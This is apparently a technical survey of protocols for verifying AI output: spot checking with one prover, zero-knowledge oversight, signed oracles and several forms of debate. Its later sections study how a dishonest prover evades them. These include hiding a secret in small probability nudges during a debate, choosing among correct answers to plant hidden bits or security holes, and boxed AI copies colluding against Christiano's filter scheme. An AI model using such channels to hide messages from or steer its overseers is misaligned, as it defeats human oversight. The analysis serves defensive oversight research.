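In exchange, debate needs stronger assumptions about the provers. Chen, Kalai and Xi list three: the two AI models have a real incentive to oppose each other, they are equally able, and one of them is truthful. Chen, Kalai and Xi therefore ask how much a verifier can do with one prover when the computation depends on an oracle.

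### When every answer matters

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* that one prover is not enough for every computation. For any time limit t, they describe a problem that a computer with a random oracle can solve in about t steps. No verifier can reliably check the answer unless the number of questions it asks the oracle is at least a fixed fraction of t, however long it talks to the prover.

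Their problem asks for the parities of blocks of oracle answers. Suppose there is one block of 10,000 answers, and the verifier asks about 100 of them. A dishonest prover can do the following:

1. Choose one of the 10,000 questions at random.
2. Pretend that the oracle gave the opposite answer to it.
3. Run the honest prover's program on that basis, and claim the resulting parity.

The dishonest prover sends exactly what an honest prover would send if that one answer were different. The verifier can catch the lie only by asking that question, which it does 1% of the time. To catch the lie half the time, it would have to ask 5,000 questions.

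The lie takes little more work than an honest proof, so it doesn't help to assume, as Kilian's protocol does, that the prover has limited computing power.

A person's verdicts follow patterns, unlike the answers of a random oracle. The theorem rules out a method that works for every oracle, but it does not rule out methods that exploit some regularity in the answers or in how the computation uses them.

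### One prover and 200 questions

Chen, Kalai and Xi start with error-tolerant computations. A computation is error-tolerant at level ε if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change, no matter which ones. (They call this "robust", but Schöning's robust machines must be correct however many answers are wrong.) If yes wins a poll by 60% to 40%, the result tolerates changes to just under 10% of the answers, whereas changing any one of 10,000 answers changes their parity.

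In some computations, later questions depend on earlier answers, so changing one answer can change many later questions. The definition counts only the answers that someone changed and assumes that the oracle answers the new questions truthfully.

For a computation that asks 10,000 questions and tolerates 1% errors, their simplest protocol works like this:

1. The verifier sends the prover a key for a hash function.
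2. The prover runs the computation, writes down every question and answer, and sends the root of a hash tree built on this record.
3. The prover uses Kilian's protocol to show that it has a record with this root, and that the computation accepts when it uses the answers in the record.
4. The verifier picks 200 entries at random, and the prover opens them.
5. The verifier puts those 200 questions to the reader, and accepts if every answer matches.

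The claim in step 3 doesn't mention the oracle, because the oracle's answers are now part of a written record. Methods that don't relativise therefore work again, and only steps 4 and 5 have to connect the record to the reader.

If at most 100 answers in the record are false, the output is still right. If more than 100 are false, 200 random checks miss all of them with probability at most 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Around 1,375 checks bring this below one in a million. The protocol uses 2/ε checks however long the computation is, so a million questions would also need only 200.

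The hash tree binds only provers with limited computing power. For provers without that limit, the paper uses interactive proofs of proximity. The verifier reads a few entries of a long record and rejects, with high probability, if the record is far from every record that would support the claim. This normally requires a record that the prover can't alter, but here the prover supplies the entries. The verifier can check the answers with the reader, but it must also establish that the computation would have produced those questions.

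If the questions depend only on the input, the GKR protocol can prove that they are the right questions. If they depend on earlier answers, the prover first sends a checksum for each level of questions. The verifier then works back from the last level to the first, using a proof of proximity at each. The checksums stop the prover from switching between two records that are both nearly correct.

In this table, n is the length of the input, ℓ the number of oracle questions in the computation, D the depth of its circuit, and d the number of levels of questions. The first two protocols have an error of at most 2^(−σ). The table omits constant and logarithmic factors, the length of each question, and the hash function's security settings.

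| Setting | Sound against | Verifier's questions | Verifier's time | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-tolerant, questions fixed by the input | any prover | σ/ε | σ(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | D |
| Error-tolerant, d levels of questions | any prover | σd/ε | σd(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | dD |
| Error-tolerant, any questions | polynomial-time provers | 1/ε | 1/ε + n | constant |
| Low-degree oracle | polynomial-time provers | 1 | n | log n |

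The first two protocols save the reader more work than they save the verifier's computer. With a billion questions and a tolerance of 1%, εℓ is ten million, so the verifier's time is at least ten million times D. A computation that tolerates 1% errors also tolerates 0.01%, so the verifier can set ε to 0.01%. That makes the εℓD term a hundred times smaller, but the reader has to answer a hundred times as many questions.

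### What spot checks miss

The contract that motivates this work is not error-tolerant if every passage has to be right. Suppose the reader would accept all 10,000 passages. Changing one verdict would change the result, so the tolerance ε is below 1 in 10,000, and the formula 2/ε gives more than 20,000 checks, which would take longer than reading the contract.

Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest making tasks error-tolerant through redundancy, for example by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority. This works well against random mistakes. But if three people judge each passage, a prover can change the result by misreporting two of the 30,000 answers, both about the same passage. The tolerance is then below 1 in 15,000, and the protocol needs over 30,000 checks. Having more people judge each passage doesn't help, because a prover can always choose to misreport the answers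 that most affect the result. The paper leaves open which realistic tasks are error-tolerant and how to define redundancy precisely.

One could settle for a weaker claim, such as that nearly all the passages are acceptable. A prover could then slip in one harmful clause with a single false answer, which 200 random checks out of 10,000 would find only 2% of the time. Random checks limit how many answers are false, but give little information about which ones. The guarantee also covers only the computation's output. A verifier that also uses the record, for example to list the passages that need renegotiating, may be relying on up to 100 false answers out of the 10,000. If the reader objects to few passages, those false answers could make up most of the list.

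An inconsistent reader can make an honest prover fail. If the reader answers a repeated question differently 1% of the time, an honest prover passes all 200 checks only about 13% of the time. The verifier could allow a few mismatches, but it would then need more checks to tell an honest prover from a dishonest one. If the reader consistently misjudges some kind of passage, the protocol reproduces the mistake.

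The protocol also assumes that the honest prover can get all 10,000 answers. An AI that accurately predicts the reader's verdicts could supply them. Otherwise, people have to. The verifier needs an exact description of the computation, including which questions to ask and how to combine the answers. Chen, Kalai and Xi list as an open problem how to handle tasks that nobody knows how to break down this way.

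### Oracles that are polynomials

The last row of the table needs no error tolerance, but it requires the oracle to be a low-degree polynomial whose value the parties can query at any point of a finite field (a number system such as arithmetic modulo a large prime).

For example, suppose the oracle squares its input, and the computation's questions to it are 2, 4 and 6. The prover finds two polynomials, G(i) = 2i for the questions and F(i) = 4i² for the answers. It commits to both and proves that the computation accepts with these questions and answers. The verifier picks a random number, say 10, and the prover opens G(10) = 20 and F(10) = 400. The verifier then asks the oracle for its value at 20, which is 400, matching F(10).

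If the prover falsely reports the third answer as 37 instead of 36, it needs a different polynomial for the answers. The polynomial 4i² + (i − 1)(i − 2)/2 fits 4, 16 and 37, but it equals 436 at i = 10 instead of 400, so the verifier rejects. As in sum-check, checking a random point in a large field almost always exposes even one false answer.

Any database can be extended to a polynomial in this way. As with the four verdicts, computing the extension's value at the point the verifier picks generally requires reading the whole database. The method therefore suits a database whose operator will do this work, but not a human reader, who can't answer at such points. Chen, Kalai and Xi present the method as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

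### Checking a claim about secret data

Sometimes the verifier shouldn't see the data behind a claim. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) gives the example of an AI that uses medical records to assess whether an employee is fit to work at heights. The employer has no right to see the records but needs to know that the conclusion is sound, which depends on a physician's judgement.

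A proof is zero knowledge if the verifier learns nothing from it except that the claim is true. More precisely, an efficient program that doesn't know the secret must be able to produce on its own something nearly indistinguishable from everything the verifier sees. The taste test has this property when Arthur follows the rules. He already knows which cup holds which drink, so he could have written down Marla's correct answers himself. He learns that she can taste the difference, but not how she does it.

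Standard cryptography provides zero-knowledge proofs for ordinary NP claims. Chiesa and colleagues prove that such proofs are impossible in general for claims that depend on an oracle, even if the verifier may run much longer than the computation.

The proof uses a table of random bits with 2ᵐ rows and m columns. The claim is that some row contains only zeros, and the secret is that row's label. In a simplified version of drug discovery, each row is a molecule, each column is a laboratory test, and a zero means the molecule passed. To look up an entry, you have to name its row, just as you have to give a laboratory a sample of a molecule to have it tested.

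About 37% of such tables have no all-zero row. Given one of these, a dishonest prover can pick a row at random, pretend that it is all zeros, and run the honest prover's program. It then sends exactly the messages an honest prover would send about a table where that row really was all zeros. The verifier should reject the first table and accept the second, but the two differ only in that row. To tell them apart, the verifier has to look at the row, and it can't do that without knowing the row's label, which is the secret.

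The proof shows that, for large tables, three probabilities must add up to more than 0.36: that an honest prover fails, that a dishonest one succeeds, and that someone who has seen everything the verifier saw can name an all-zero row. A nearly error-free protocol therefore reveals a complete witness more than a third of the time. Barbara and colleagues had used the same table to show that the prover's messages must be roughly as long as the witness, even if the verifier can ask many more questions than the computation uses.

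Debate doesn't guarantee privacy. If both provers know the secret, the dishonest one can send it to the verifier. If only the prover making the claim knows it, we can treat the opponent and the verifier together as the verifier in a one-prover protocol, so the theorem applies. Error tolerance doesn't guarantee privacy either, because a spot check on a molecule reveals it to the verifier.

### Signed answers

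In these impossibility proofs, the prover invents oracle answers, and the verifier can detect this only by asking the oracle the same questions. Digital signatures remove the need to ask. A signer uses a secret key to attach a code to a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check the code, but nobody without the secret key can feasibly produce a valid code for a new message.

Suppose the physician signs each answer together with the question. Chiesa and colleagues show that any computation that uses the oracle can then have a proof that is both private and cheap to check:

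1. The prover runs the computation on the secret data and collects every question, answer and signature.
2. It keeps all of this to itself.
3. It gives a zero-knowledge proof that it holds data and a signed record with which the computation accepts, and that every signature is valid.

The claim in step 3 is an ordinary NP claim, because checking a signature takes only arithmetic. The verifier asks the oracle only for the public key. For a computation of T steps, the verifier's work grows only with the logarithm of T and the length of the input. To prove a false claim, a prover would have to forge a signature. The protocol is secure against polynomial-time provers if collision-resistant hash functions exist, which are functions where nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output.

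This also works for the parity of 10,000 answers, which no unsigned protocol with a single prover could verify. Chiesa and Tromer used signatures in 2010 to make checking efficient when the oracle is random. The 2026 paper adds privacy and extends the method to other oracles.

Chiesa and colleagues present signed oracles as an alternative to debate and error tolerance for supervising AI. Signed oracles reduce the verifier's work, but not the work of the person who answers. Someone still has to judge all 10,000 questions and sign the answers, whereas the spot-checking protocol needs only 200 human answers if the AI can predict the rest. Signing suits a database or a model much better, because trusted hardware can sign its answers automatically. It can also suit human judgement when many verifiers need to rely on the same signed answers.

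The signer, too, must be trusted to sign only genuine answers and to keep its key and the confidential questions it sees secret. The paper's signer gives the same answer and signature whenever someone repeats a question, but a physician with no record of earlier answers might not. If a physician would call a borderline case "fit" one time in ten, a prover that asks ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one signed "fit", and it can leave the other answers out of its proof.

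The public claim must also identify whose data it concerns. Otherwise the prover could use a different employee's validly signed records to truthfully show that someone is fit to work at heights.

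## Debate between provers with limited computing power

The proof that debate can decide every problem in PSPACE assumes that both provers play perfectly, which can take exponential time. A prover with limited computing power may know that its opponent's argument is wrong but be unable to say where. Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020). Below, the claimant is the prover that defends a claim, and the challenger is the prover that disputes it.

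### A flaw that neither side can find

Suppose the claimant says that a 617-digit number N is prime, but N is the product of two large primes that nobody knows. Both provers can run a fast primality test and see that the claim is false. The claimant splits the possible divisors, from 2 up to the square root of N, into ten ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a divisor. Nine of these ten statements are true. The challenger has to pick the false one, and the claimant then splits that range into ten more. The challenger would have to factor N to pick correctly every time. By contrast, in the earlier debate about the number of primes up to 16, the opponent could count the primes in each half.

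Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe that works for any false claim F. The claimant chooses a statement A that neither prover can settle and that each considers about 50% likely. It then defends F with two statements:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

If A is true, the second statement is false. If A is false, the first statement is false and the second counts as true because its condition fails. So exactly one statement is false, and neither prover knows which. The claimant can defend each statement by splitting it in the same way, each time using a new statement that is 50% likely to be true. After ten levels of splitting, there are 1,024 statements, exactly one of which is false.

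A debate follows a single path through these levels, so a challenger that must guess has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false statement in each debate. It would need about 710 debates for an even chance of finding it. Adding ten more levels requires only ten more splits from the claimant, but it raises the number of places to search to about a million.

The judge can't solve this by ruling against every long argument that the challenger says must contain a mistake somewhere. Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step, and a dishonest challenger can make the same claim about them. Barnes and Christiano concede that the factoring example is too easy to spot, because the honest prover might convince the judge that divisors are hard to find and that a proof of the primality test is easy to check. But for all the physics questions they were studying, they could build obfuscated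 arguments that couldn't be spotted this way.

They conclude that if the debaters run in polynomial time, we can trust only conclusions in MA, the version of NP in which the verifier may toss coins. In practice, for us to trust an argument, it must be short enough for the debaters to check in full, or so robust that it fails only if many of its steps are wrong. Later protocols develop both approaches.

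### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed doubly efficient debate for arguments that the provers can write out in full. An honest prover on either side must be able to win with a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The verifier must do much less work than the computation requires.

The debate is about a computation of T steps, some of which require a human judgement. Both provers know the instructions and can predict the human answers. The simplest version works like the earlier debate about the gates of a circuit. The claimant writes down the result of every step, and the challenger names one it says is wrong. The verifier redoes that step using the earlier results it depends on, and asks a person for the judgement if the step requires one. The claimant wins if the result matches what it wrote down.

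If the final result is false, the claimant's record of the computation must differ from the correct one somewhere. Everything before the first difference is correct, so the error must be in the step where they first differ. The challenger finds that step by running the computation and comparing the two records. If the claimant's record is correct, the challenger has no wrong step to point to.

In a debate about a computation of T steps, each prover's work grows as T log T and the verifier's as l log T, where l is the length of a question. For a million steps, each prover does about 20 million operations, up to a constant factor, and a person answers at most one question. Debate can therefore settle the parity of 10,000 human verdicts, which a single prover can't prove unless the verifier asks about thousands of them. The verifier can ask about so few in a debate because the challenger predicts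 all 10,000 verdicts itself.

If the verifier can't look up single entries in a long record, the provers can repeatedly halve the disputed computation. The claimant sends the contents of the computer's memory at the midpoint, the challenger says which half contains an error, and they repeat this on that half until one step is left. A computation of a million steps takes 20 rounds. The verifier has to read each copy of the memory, so its work grows with the amount of memory used. The challenger can find the wrong half by running both halves, so obfuscation isn't a problem here.

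The claimant may also have to find the solution. In that case, it sends a proposed plan with a justification, and the debate is about the computation that checks them. People answer the verifier's questions only during training. Once the system is in use, the user trusts the claimant's output unless the challenger objects.

All of this requires the claimant to write out a complete argument in which a person could judge every step. A model that has learned a shortcut to an answer may be unable to do that, because an argument people can follow could be far longer than the model's own computation.

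### When people give different answers

People often disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also treat each human answer as random, with a fixed probability of yes for each question. At each step, the claimant now reports the probability that the result is yes. The two provers then draw the result together. Each supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, and they add the two numbers and keep only the fractional part. If that fraction is at most the reported probability, the result is yes. The draw is fair if at least one prover is honest.

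The challenger can stop the debate at any step and dispute the reported probability. The verifier then collects many human answers to that question. In the paper's example, a model reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn and is told to leave out any with a clear methodological flaw. The claimant leaves one out and reports that 75% of raters would see such a flaw in it. If the challenger objects, raters vote on that study, and the claimant wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

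Errors too small to detect at any one step can add up over a long computation. The theorem therefore requires the computation to be K-Lipschitz, meaning that if each question's probability of yes changes by no more than δ, the probability that the final answer is yes changes by less than K × δ. The number of human answers then grows as K², and the provers' work grows as K² × T log T. The verifier accepts true claims with probability at least 3/5 and false ones with probability at most 2/5, and repeating the debate widens the gap.

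If the computation takes the majority of 10,000 independent answers, each with a 60% chance of being yes, K is about 9. If it accepts a contract only when all 10,000 passages are acceptable, K can be 10,000. K² is then 100 million, so reading the contract would take much less work. Long contracts are the paper's main motivation, but in the worst case only the version with consistent human answers saves work on them.

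The number of human answers doesn't grow with the length of the computation, but even for K = 1, the protocol as written uses 192 × 150² × ln 100 answers, or about 20 million, to settle a dispute. Choosing the constants more carefully could probably reduce this a great deal.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

The main attraction of the original debate proposal was that the debaters could explore one path through an argument too large to write down. Doubly efficient debate gives this up. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) restores it by turning the challenger into an estimator, which estimates how likely each part of the argument is to be true and doesn't have to find the flaw.

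First, the claimant answers the main question and the estimator gives its probability that the answer is yes. They then go through d levels:

1. The claimant says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right. It also splits the claim into q subclaims, with an agreed rule for combining their answers.
2. The estimator gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.
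3. The verifier draws one combination according to these probabilities and applies the rule, which gives 1 for true or 0 for false. If the claimant said "too low", it receives this result minus the estimator's earlier probability. If it said "too high", it receives the opposite amount.
4. The claimant picks a subclaim for the next level.

At the last level, a human judgement takes the place of the draw. The estimator always loses what the claimant gains.

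Suppose a claim is true only if all ten of its subclaims are, and one of them is false, but nobody knows which. The estimator can report that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Every combination of truth values the verifier draws then makes the main claim false, which agrees with the estimator's earlier probability of 0%. Each subclaim on its own has a 90% probability of being true. If the claimant picks one and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 otherwise, so on average it gains nothing from the obfuscation.

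But a dishonest estimator can use the same numbers against a true claim. If all ten subclaims are true, it has misjudged the main claim by 100 percentage points but each subclaim by only 10. After five such levels, the error that a human could detect may be as small as 1 in 100,000. An honest claimant therefore needs an argument in which a large error about the main claim can't be split into such small errors about subclaims.

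### Stability, and what the theorem guarantees

A step in an argument is ρ-stable if, for any ε, the combined answer is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε when each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. If a step depends on ten true subclaims all holding, ρ is 10. Suppose instead that the claim is that more than half of 600 studies show that a drug works, and 400 of them do. The combined answer is then wrong only if there are errors in at least 100 of those 400. An estimator that gets a random 100 of them wrong has a 1/4 chance of error on each, but its combined answer is always wrong, so ρ is 4.

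The protocol multiplies the payments by ρ at each level closer to the human judgement, so that a lie which starts large and shrinks still costs the estimator more than it gains. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things:

- Completeness: if the claimant can answer every subclaim it raises and every step is ρ-stable, honesty earns it at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, however powerful the estimator is.
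- Soundness: for every claimant there is an estimator, with computing needs tied to the claimant's, that limits the claimant's average payment to 1/ρ^(d+1) times the fraction of questions it answers correctly, plus a small amount η.

Wrong answers therefore reduce the claimant's reward, so if training reaches an equilibrium in which the claimant settles on a strategy first and the estimator adapts to it, the claimant answers nearly all questions correctly. To approach such an equilibrium, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest updating the estimator several times for each update to the claimant.

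Soundness doesn't require stability, so a fragile argument doesn't help a claimant defend a false claim. A claimant also loses when defending a true claim if they can find only fragile arguments for it. The first version of the paper defined stability through conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. Chen, Li and Xun, who are now among the paper's authors, found the error, and the July 2026 revision uses the definition above.

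The estimator may need about q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η² steps, where n is the input length, and each step may run the claimant's own strategy. The proof starts with an estimator that assigns every combination the same probability. As long as the claimant has a test that distinguishes the estimates from the truth on average, the proof adjusts the estimates to defeat that test. Each adjustment adds a piece to the estimator, and the number of adjustments is limited. But choosing them requires the true answers, which could take exponential time to compute. The proof therefore shows that a good estimator exists, but training would have to find one.

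The formula also limits how much work the protocol is guaranteed to save. Since η must be smaller than 1/ρ^(d+1), the work includes a factor of about ρ^(2d). This factor is smaller than q^d, the number of statements at the bottom of the full argument, only if ρ is below √q. For this to hold with ρ = 4, a majority vote needs at least 17 subclaims per step, and q × 2^(3q) is then about 4 × 10¹⁶. A trained estimator may need much less work than this upper bound, but the theorem guarantees no saving for arguments of realistic size.

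### Checking where the argument is sensitive

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same stable arguments. The claimant splits its claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. The challenger either shows that the result is too sensitive to errors, in which case the claimant loses, or picks a subclaim at random for the next level. After d levels, a person judges the one remaining statement.

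Fractional block sensitivity makes "too sensitive" precise. A set of answers is a sensitive block if reversing all of them changes the result. Each answer gets a weight of zero or more, chosen so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest possible total weight, and it equals the smallest ρ for which the step is ρ-stable. In the drug example, every sensitive block includes at least 100 of the 400 positive studies, so it is enough to give each of the 400 a weight of 1/100, for a total of 4.

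The challenger picks each subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. If the main claim is false, the claimant's false answers form a sensitive block, because correcting them changes the result. The weights in this block add up to at least 1, and all the weights together add up to at most ρ, so the challenger picks a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ. The same bound holds at each level, which gives the main theorem that a claimant defending a false claim loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d, whatever its strategy. The challenger needs to understand how each claim depends on its subclaims, but it doesn't need to know which statements are false.

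Here are three kinds of argument with five levels:

| Rule at each step | ρ | Guaranteed chance of catching a false claim | Statements at the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| more than half of 600 must hold, and the claimant says 400 do | 4 | 1 in 1,024 | 78 trillion |
| more than half of 99 must hold, and the claimant says 50 do | 50 | 1 in 312.5 million | 9.5 billion |
| all ten must hold | 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 |

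In the first case, about 4,700 debates catch a false claim with probability 99%, and each needs one human judgement. In the last case, the challenger does no better than picking one of the 100,000 statements at random.

An honest claimant always wins if it can find an argument with sensitivity at most ρ at each step and can answer all the subclaims. Prover-estimator debate guarantees correct answers only on average over many questions, and its estimator may have to depend on the claimant's strategy. Li and colleagues' guarantee holds for each question separately. In their protocol, honesty is the best strategy for each prover whatever the other does, which they expect to make training more stable.

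They also prove that no protocol of this kind can do much better. If every step has sensitivity at least ρ and the statements at the bottom are all different, a checker that is right 90% of the time must ask at least 0.8 × ρ^d questions, or 819 in the first case. A checker that asks fewer will probably miss some set of answers that could reverse the conclusion, as in the parity argument for a single prover.

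This bound applies to the total number of questions that the challenger and the judge ask, including those the challenger answers by predicting the human verdict. It is therefore consistent with doubly efficient debate, where a person answers one question but the challenger works through the whole record.

The error-tolerant computations that Chen and colleagues check with a single prover also have low sensitivity. If changing any 1% of the answers leaves the result the same, ρ is at most about 100. In a mathematical proof every step may matter, so ρ can be as large as the number of steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and debate the subclaims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Li and colleagues conclude that more efficient debates would have to use human judgement as something other than a black box.

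### Winning a debate while passing on a secret

All of these guarantees concern the verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies a claimant that wants to win the debate and also use it for another purpose. In the paper's example, the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe, and the claimant also wants to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage.

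The model uses doubly efficient debate with random human answers. The claimant knows the answer to a second yes/no question that isn't part of the debate. At each step, it estimates the probability honestly, then adds a small amount Δ if the hidden answer is yes or subtracts Δ if it is no, and reports the result. The outcomes that the provers draw from these reported probabilities therefore depend slightly on the hidden answer.

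The protocol has to tolerate small errors because honest estimates come from samples. Holland and colleagues prove that if Δ is below 1/(16d), the claimant's chance of winning stays within 1.4 percentage points of the probability that the computation gives a yes. Here d is now the protocol's precision setting, 150 × K. Over T steps, the information the verifier could extract about the hidden answer grows at least in proportion to Δ² × T, until it reaches a fixed fraction of the initial uncertainty. This second result assumes that the hidden answer is uncertain beforehand and that the probability of yes at each step is between 1% and 99%.

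The same arithmetic applies to detecting a slightly loaded coin, which takes about 1/Δ² tosses. For K = 1, Δ has to be below 1/2400, so this claimant needs several million steps to reveal most of a single yes/no answer. In shorter debates it reveals very little unless the challenger disputes a step, in which case the disputed probability can reveal the secret at once. An honest estimate from R samples is a multiple of 1/R. Adding or subtracting Δ usually moves the estimate off those values, and anyone who knows R and Δ can then tell which was done.

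The result limits what a debate designer can infer from good incentives. To win, the claimant only has to report accurately within a margin, so a claimant that cares even slightly about the hidden question gains by using that margin. A larger reward for accuracy may not help if the claimant values the secret message more than the extra reward.

Holland and colleagues therefore let the challenger dispute the average error over the last W steps as well as the error at one step. Random errors tend to cancel out over many steps, but a constant nudge doesn't. The longer check can catch nudges as small as 1/(d√W). An honest claimant with a true claim still wins with probability at least 3/5, while a claimant that nudges by at least that much wins with probability at most 1/150.

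W has to be 256 to catch a nudge of 1/(16d). The verifier then has to collect human answers for all 256 steps, about 11 billion answers for K = 1 with the paper's constants. Smaller nudges still go undetected, so longer debates need longer windows. The check also detects only drift in one direction. A claimant could keep the average near zero by reversing the sign of its nudge at every other step, and a reader who knew the pattern could still recover the hidden answer.

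## How a prover can steer the verifier with correct answers

When a question has more than one right answer, the prover can choose which one the verifier gets. Soundness keeps the prover from getting a wrong answer accepted, but every right answer passes. A claimant who wants to pass on a secret during a debate has to hide it in the margin that the rules allow for honest errors, but the prover doesn't need such a margin here.

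Suppose 1,000 answers would pass the check. By choosing among them, the prover can send about 10 bits (log₂ 1000) to anyone who knows how it encodes them. Over 100 such tasks, it can send about 1,000 bits, enough for a message of 125 characters. The prover can also choose an answer for its effect instead of to send a message. If one in 1,000 correct programs has a security hole that the check doesn't cover, a prover choosing at random would send such a program 0.1% of the time, but a prover that wants the hole can send one every time. Repeating the check doesn't help, because the program passes every time.

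A verifier that needs only a yes or no can discard the witness after checking it, but one that asked for a program or a plan has to use what it receives. A zero-knowledge proof would hide the prover's choice of witness, but it would also withhold the program or plan the verifier needs.

### One bit per question

In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), Paul Christiano considered a prover so clever and hostile that reading anything it writes would be dangerous. Even a valid proof could contain a threat or a trick aimed at the reader. So the prover sends its proof to a filter, a simple program that checks the proof and sends the verifier only a pass or fail. The filter accepts messages for ten minutes and always reports when the ten minutes are up. Otherwise, the prover could choose which of the 600 seconds the report arrived in, and so send the verifier about nine extra bits.

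The verifier recovers a proof like this:

1. Ask for a proof of length 1, then of length 2, and so on until the filter reports a yes.
2. Find the bits of a proof of that length one at a time, as a robust machine does with a witness, by asking for a proof whose next bit is 0. After a no, the next bit is 1.

The result is the shortest proof the prover could find and, among those of that length, the first in dictionary order. The same method finds a satisfying assignment for (x or y). The assignments 01, 10 and 11 all work. The filter returns yes for "starts with 0" and no for "starts with 00", so the verifier ends up with 01.

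Each question goes to a fresh copy of the prover. The verifier frees the copy after a yes and destroys it after a no, and Christiano assumed that each copy wants to be freed more than anything else. A copy can't produce a false yes, because the filter accepts only valid proofs. It can lie only by withholding a proof it has, and then the verifier destroys the copy. If the assumption is right, every copy sends a proof whenever it can, and the prover can't influence which proof the verifier gets. The result may still be harmful if nearly all solutions are, as in Christiano's example of a world where almost every cure for cancer would also wipe out humanity.

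This method takes up to two questions per bit. Christiano also sketched a faster one, which needs only about 80 questions for a proof of a trillion bits:

1. Find the length by repeatedly halving the range of possible lengths, which takes about 40 questions.
2. Add random constraints, each of which half of all possible proofs satisfy. With k constraints, N proofs shrink to about N/2ᵏ. Another 40 or so questions find how many constraints it takes to leave about one.
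3. Let the filter pass on the whole proof that meets all the constraints.

Christiano explained in a comment that the resulting proof is then a random one instead of the lexicographically first. If two proofs remained, the prover could choose between them in step 3. The verifier can guard against this by first asking another copy for two different proofs that meet the constraints.

### Why Christiano withdrew the scheme

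The scheme fails if the copies work together. Suppose they all want the verifier to get 11 in the (x or y) example. The first copy holds back its answer to "starts with 0", and the second does the same for "starts with 10". The verifier destroys both copies and writes down 11. With a long proof, the copies could steer the verifier towards one that contains a hidden message.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in the comments that the copies could cooperate without communicating, since each could predict how the others would reason. Christiano and the commenter jimrandomh replied that a copy gains nothing by cooperating, because if it holds back a proof, it gets the outcome it likes least whatever the others do later.

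Another commenter, cousin_it, pointed out that an AI that considers many possible worlds outside its box might work out which other AIs probably exist and conspire with them. About two years later, Wei Dai asked when a copy makes its decision. It might commit to cooperating before looking for a proof, when it doesn't yet know whether it will be a winner or a loser. A copy willing to accept a small risk of destruction for a large gain could find that commitment attractive, even if it later turns out to be the one that has to sacrifice itself.

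Christiano had meant to rule this out by assuming that freedom comes first. But the argument then needs a proof of what a rational agent will do, and Christiano conceded that nobody knew how to prove even simple statements of that kind. For example, an AI might refuse its reward because it suspects that it is in a simulation and that the real reward depends on refusing. Christiano eventually added a note to the post saying that the scheme "doesn't work at all."

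A commenter, Vladimir_Nesov, asked why anyone would need the elaborate questioning if the incentives worked, since the verifier could just ask for the shortest proof. Jimrandomh answered that the filter already stops false proofs, and that the questions are meant to take away the prover's freedom to choose among true ones. That freedom is still a problem even though the scheme failed. Another commenter, jsteinhardt, suggested asking only questions with a unique answer.

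### Many proofs of the Riemann hypothesis

Christiano's example was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge released one on 20 November 2026, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude and written in Lean. It has 175,187 files and about 17 million lines (Rubinstein 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the next day that the statement and the proof are correct.

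*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) gives the size of the exported proof as 61.6 billion bytes, or about 493 billion bits. At two questions per bit and ten minutes per question, Christiano's slow method would take about 19 million years to extract it. The fast method would take 78 questions, or 13 hours. The fastest checker Sutherland ran took three and a quarter minutes to check the whole export, so a check would fit within the ten minutes allowed for each question.

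On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a rewrite of the proof, also made with Claude, in a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a readable one of about 300,000. Rubinstein confirmed that the compact edition proves exactly the same five theorems as the original. Volunteers were also trimming the original and had cut it to 13.7 million lines by 26 November, according to Dehaye (2026) in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*.

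A verifier that asks for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis should accept any of these. If a prover could write each line in just two equally valid ways, the original could carry 17.5 million hidden bits, or about 2.2 megabytes, and the compact edition could carry 9.5 kilobytes. Asking for a short proof therefore greatly reduces how much information the prover can hide, but doesn't eliminate it. The verifier also can't easily tell whether a much shorter proof exists, because the obvious way to rule one out is to try every shorter string. It therefore depends on the prover's willingness to look for one.

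Christiano's scheme also needs a filter that the prover can't fool. Commenters argued in 2010 about whether one was possible, and jimrandomh thought that proof checkers free of exploitable bugs already existed. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports a short spike in bugs found in 2026 in Lean's own checker and others, because AI models had become very good at finding them. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug unless told to. Breitner's response to these bugs is con-leche, which was the fastest checker in Sutherland's tests and has a formal proof of correctness.

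### Leaving only one answer

Some problems have only one correct answer, so the prover has no choice. Only one list of running parities passes the check described earlier, and a number has only one list of prime factors in increasing order. For other problems, the verifier itself has to narrow the set of answers it will accept.

Valiant and Vazirani showed in 1986 how to do this with random parity constraints. For each constraint, the verifier tosses a coin for each bit of the solution to decide whether to include it, then tosses one more to decide whether the included bits must have an odd or an even sum. For (x or y), the constraint "x is even" leaves only 01, while "x + y is odd" leaves 01 and 10.

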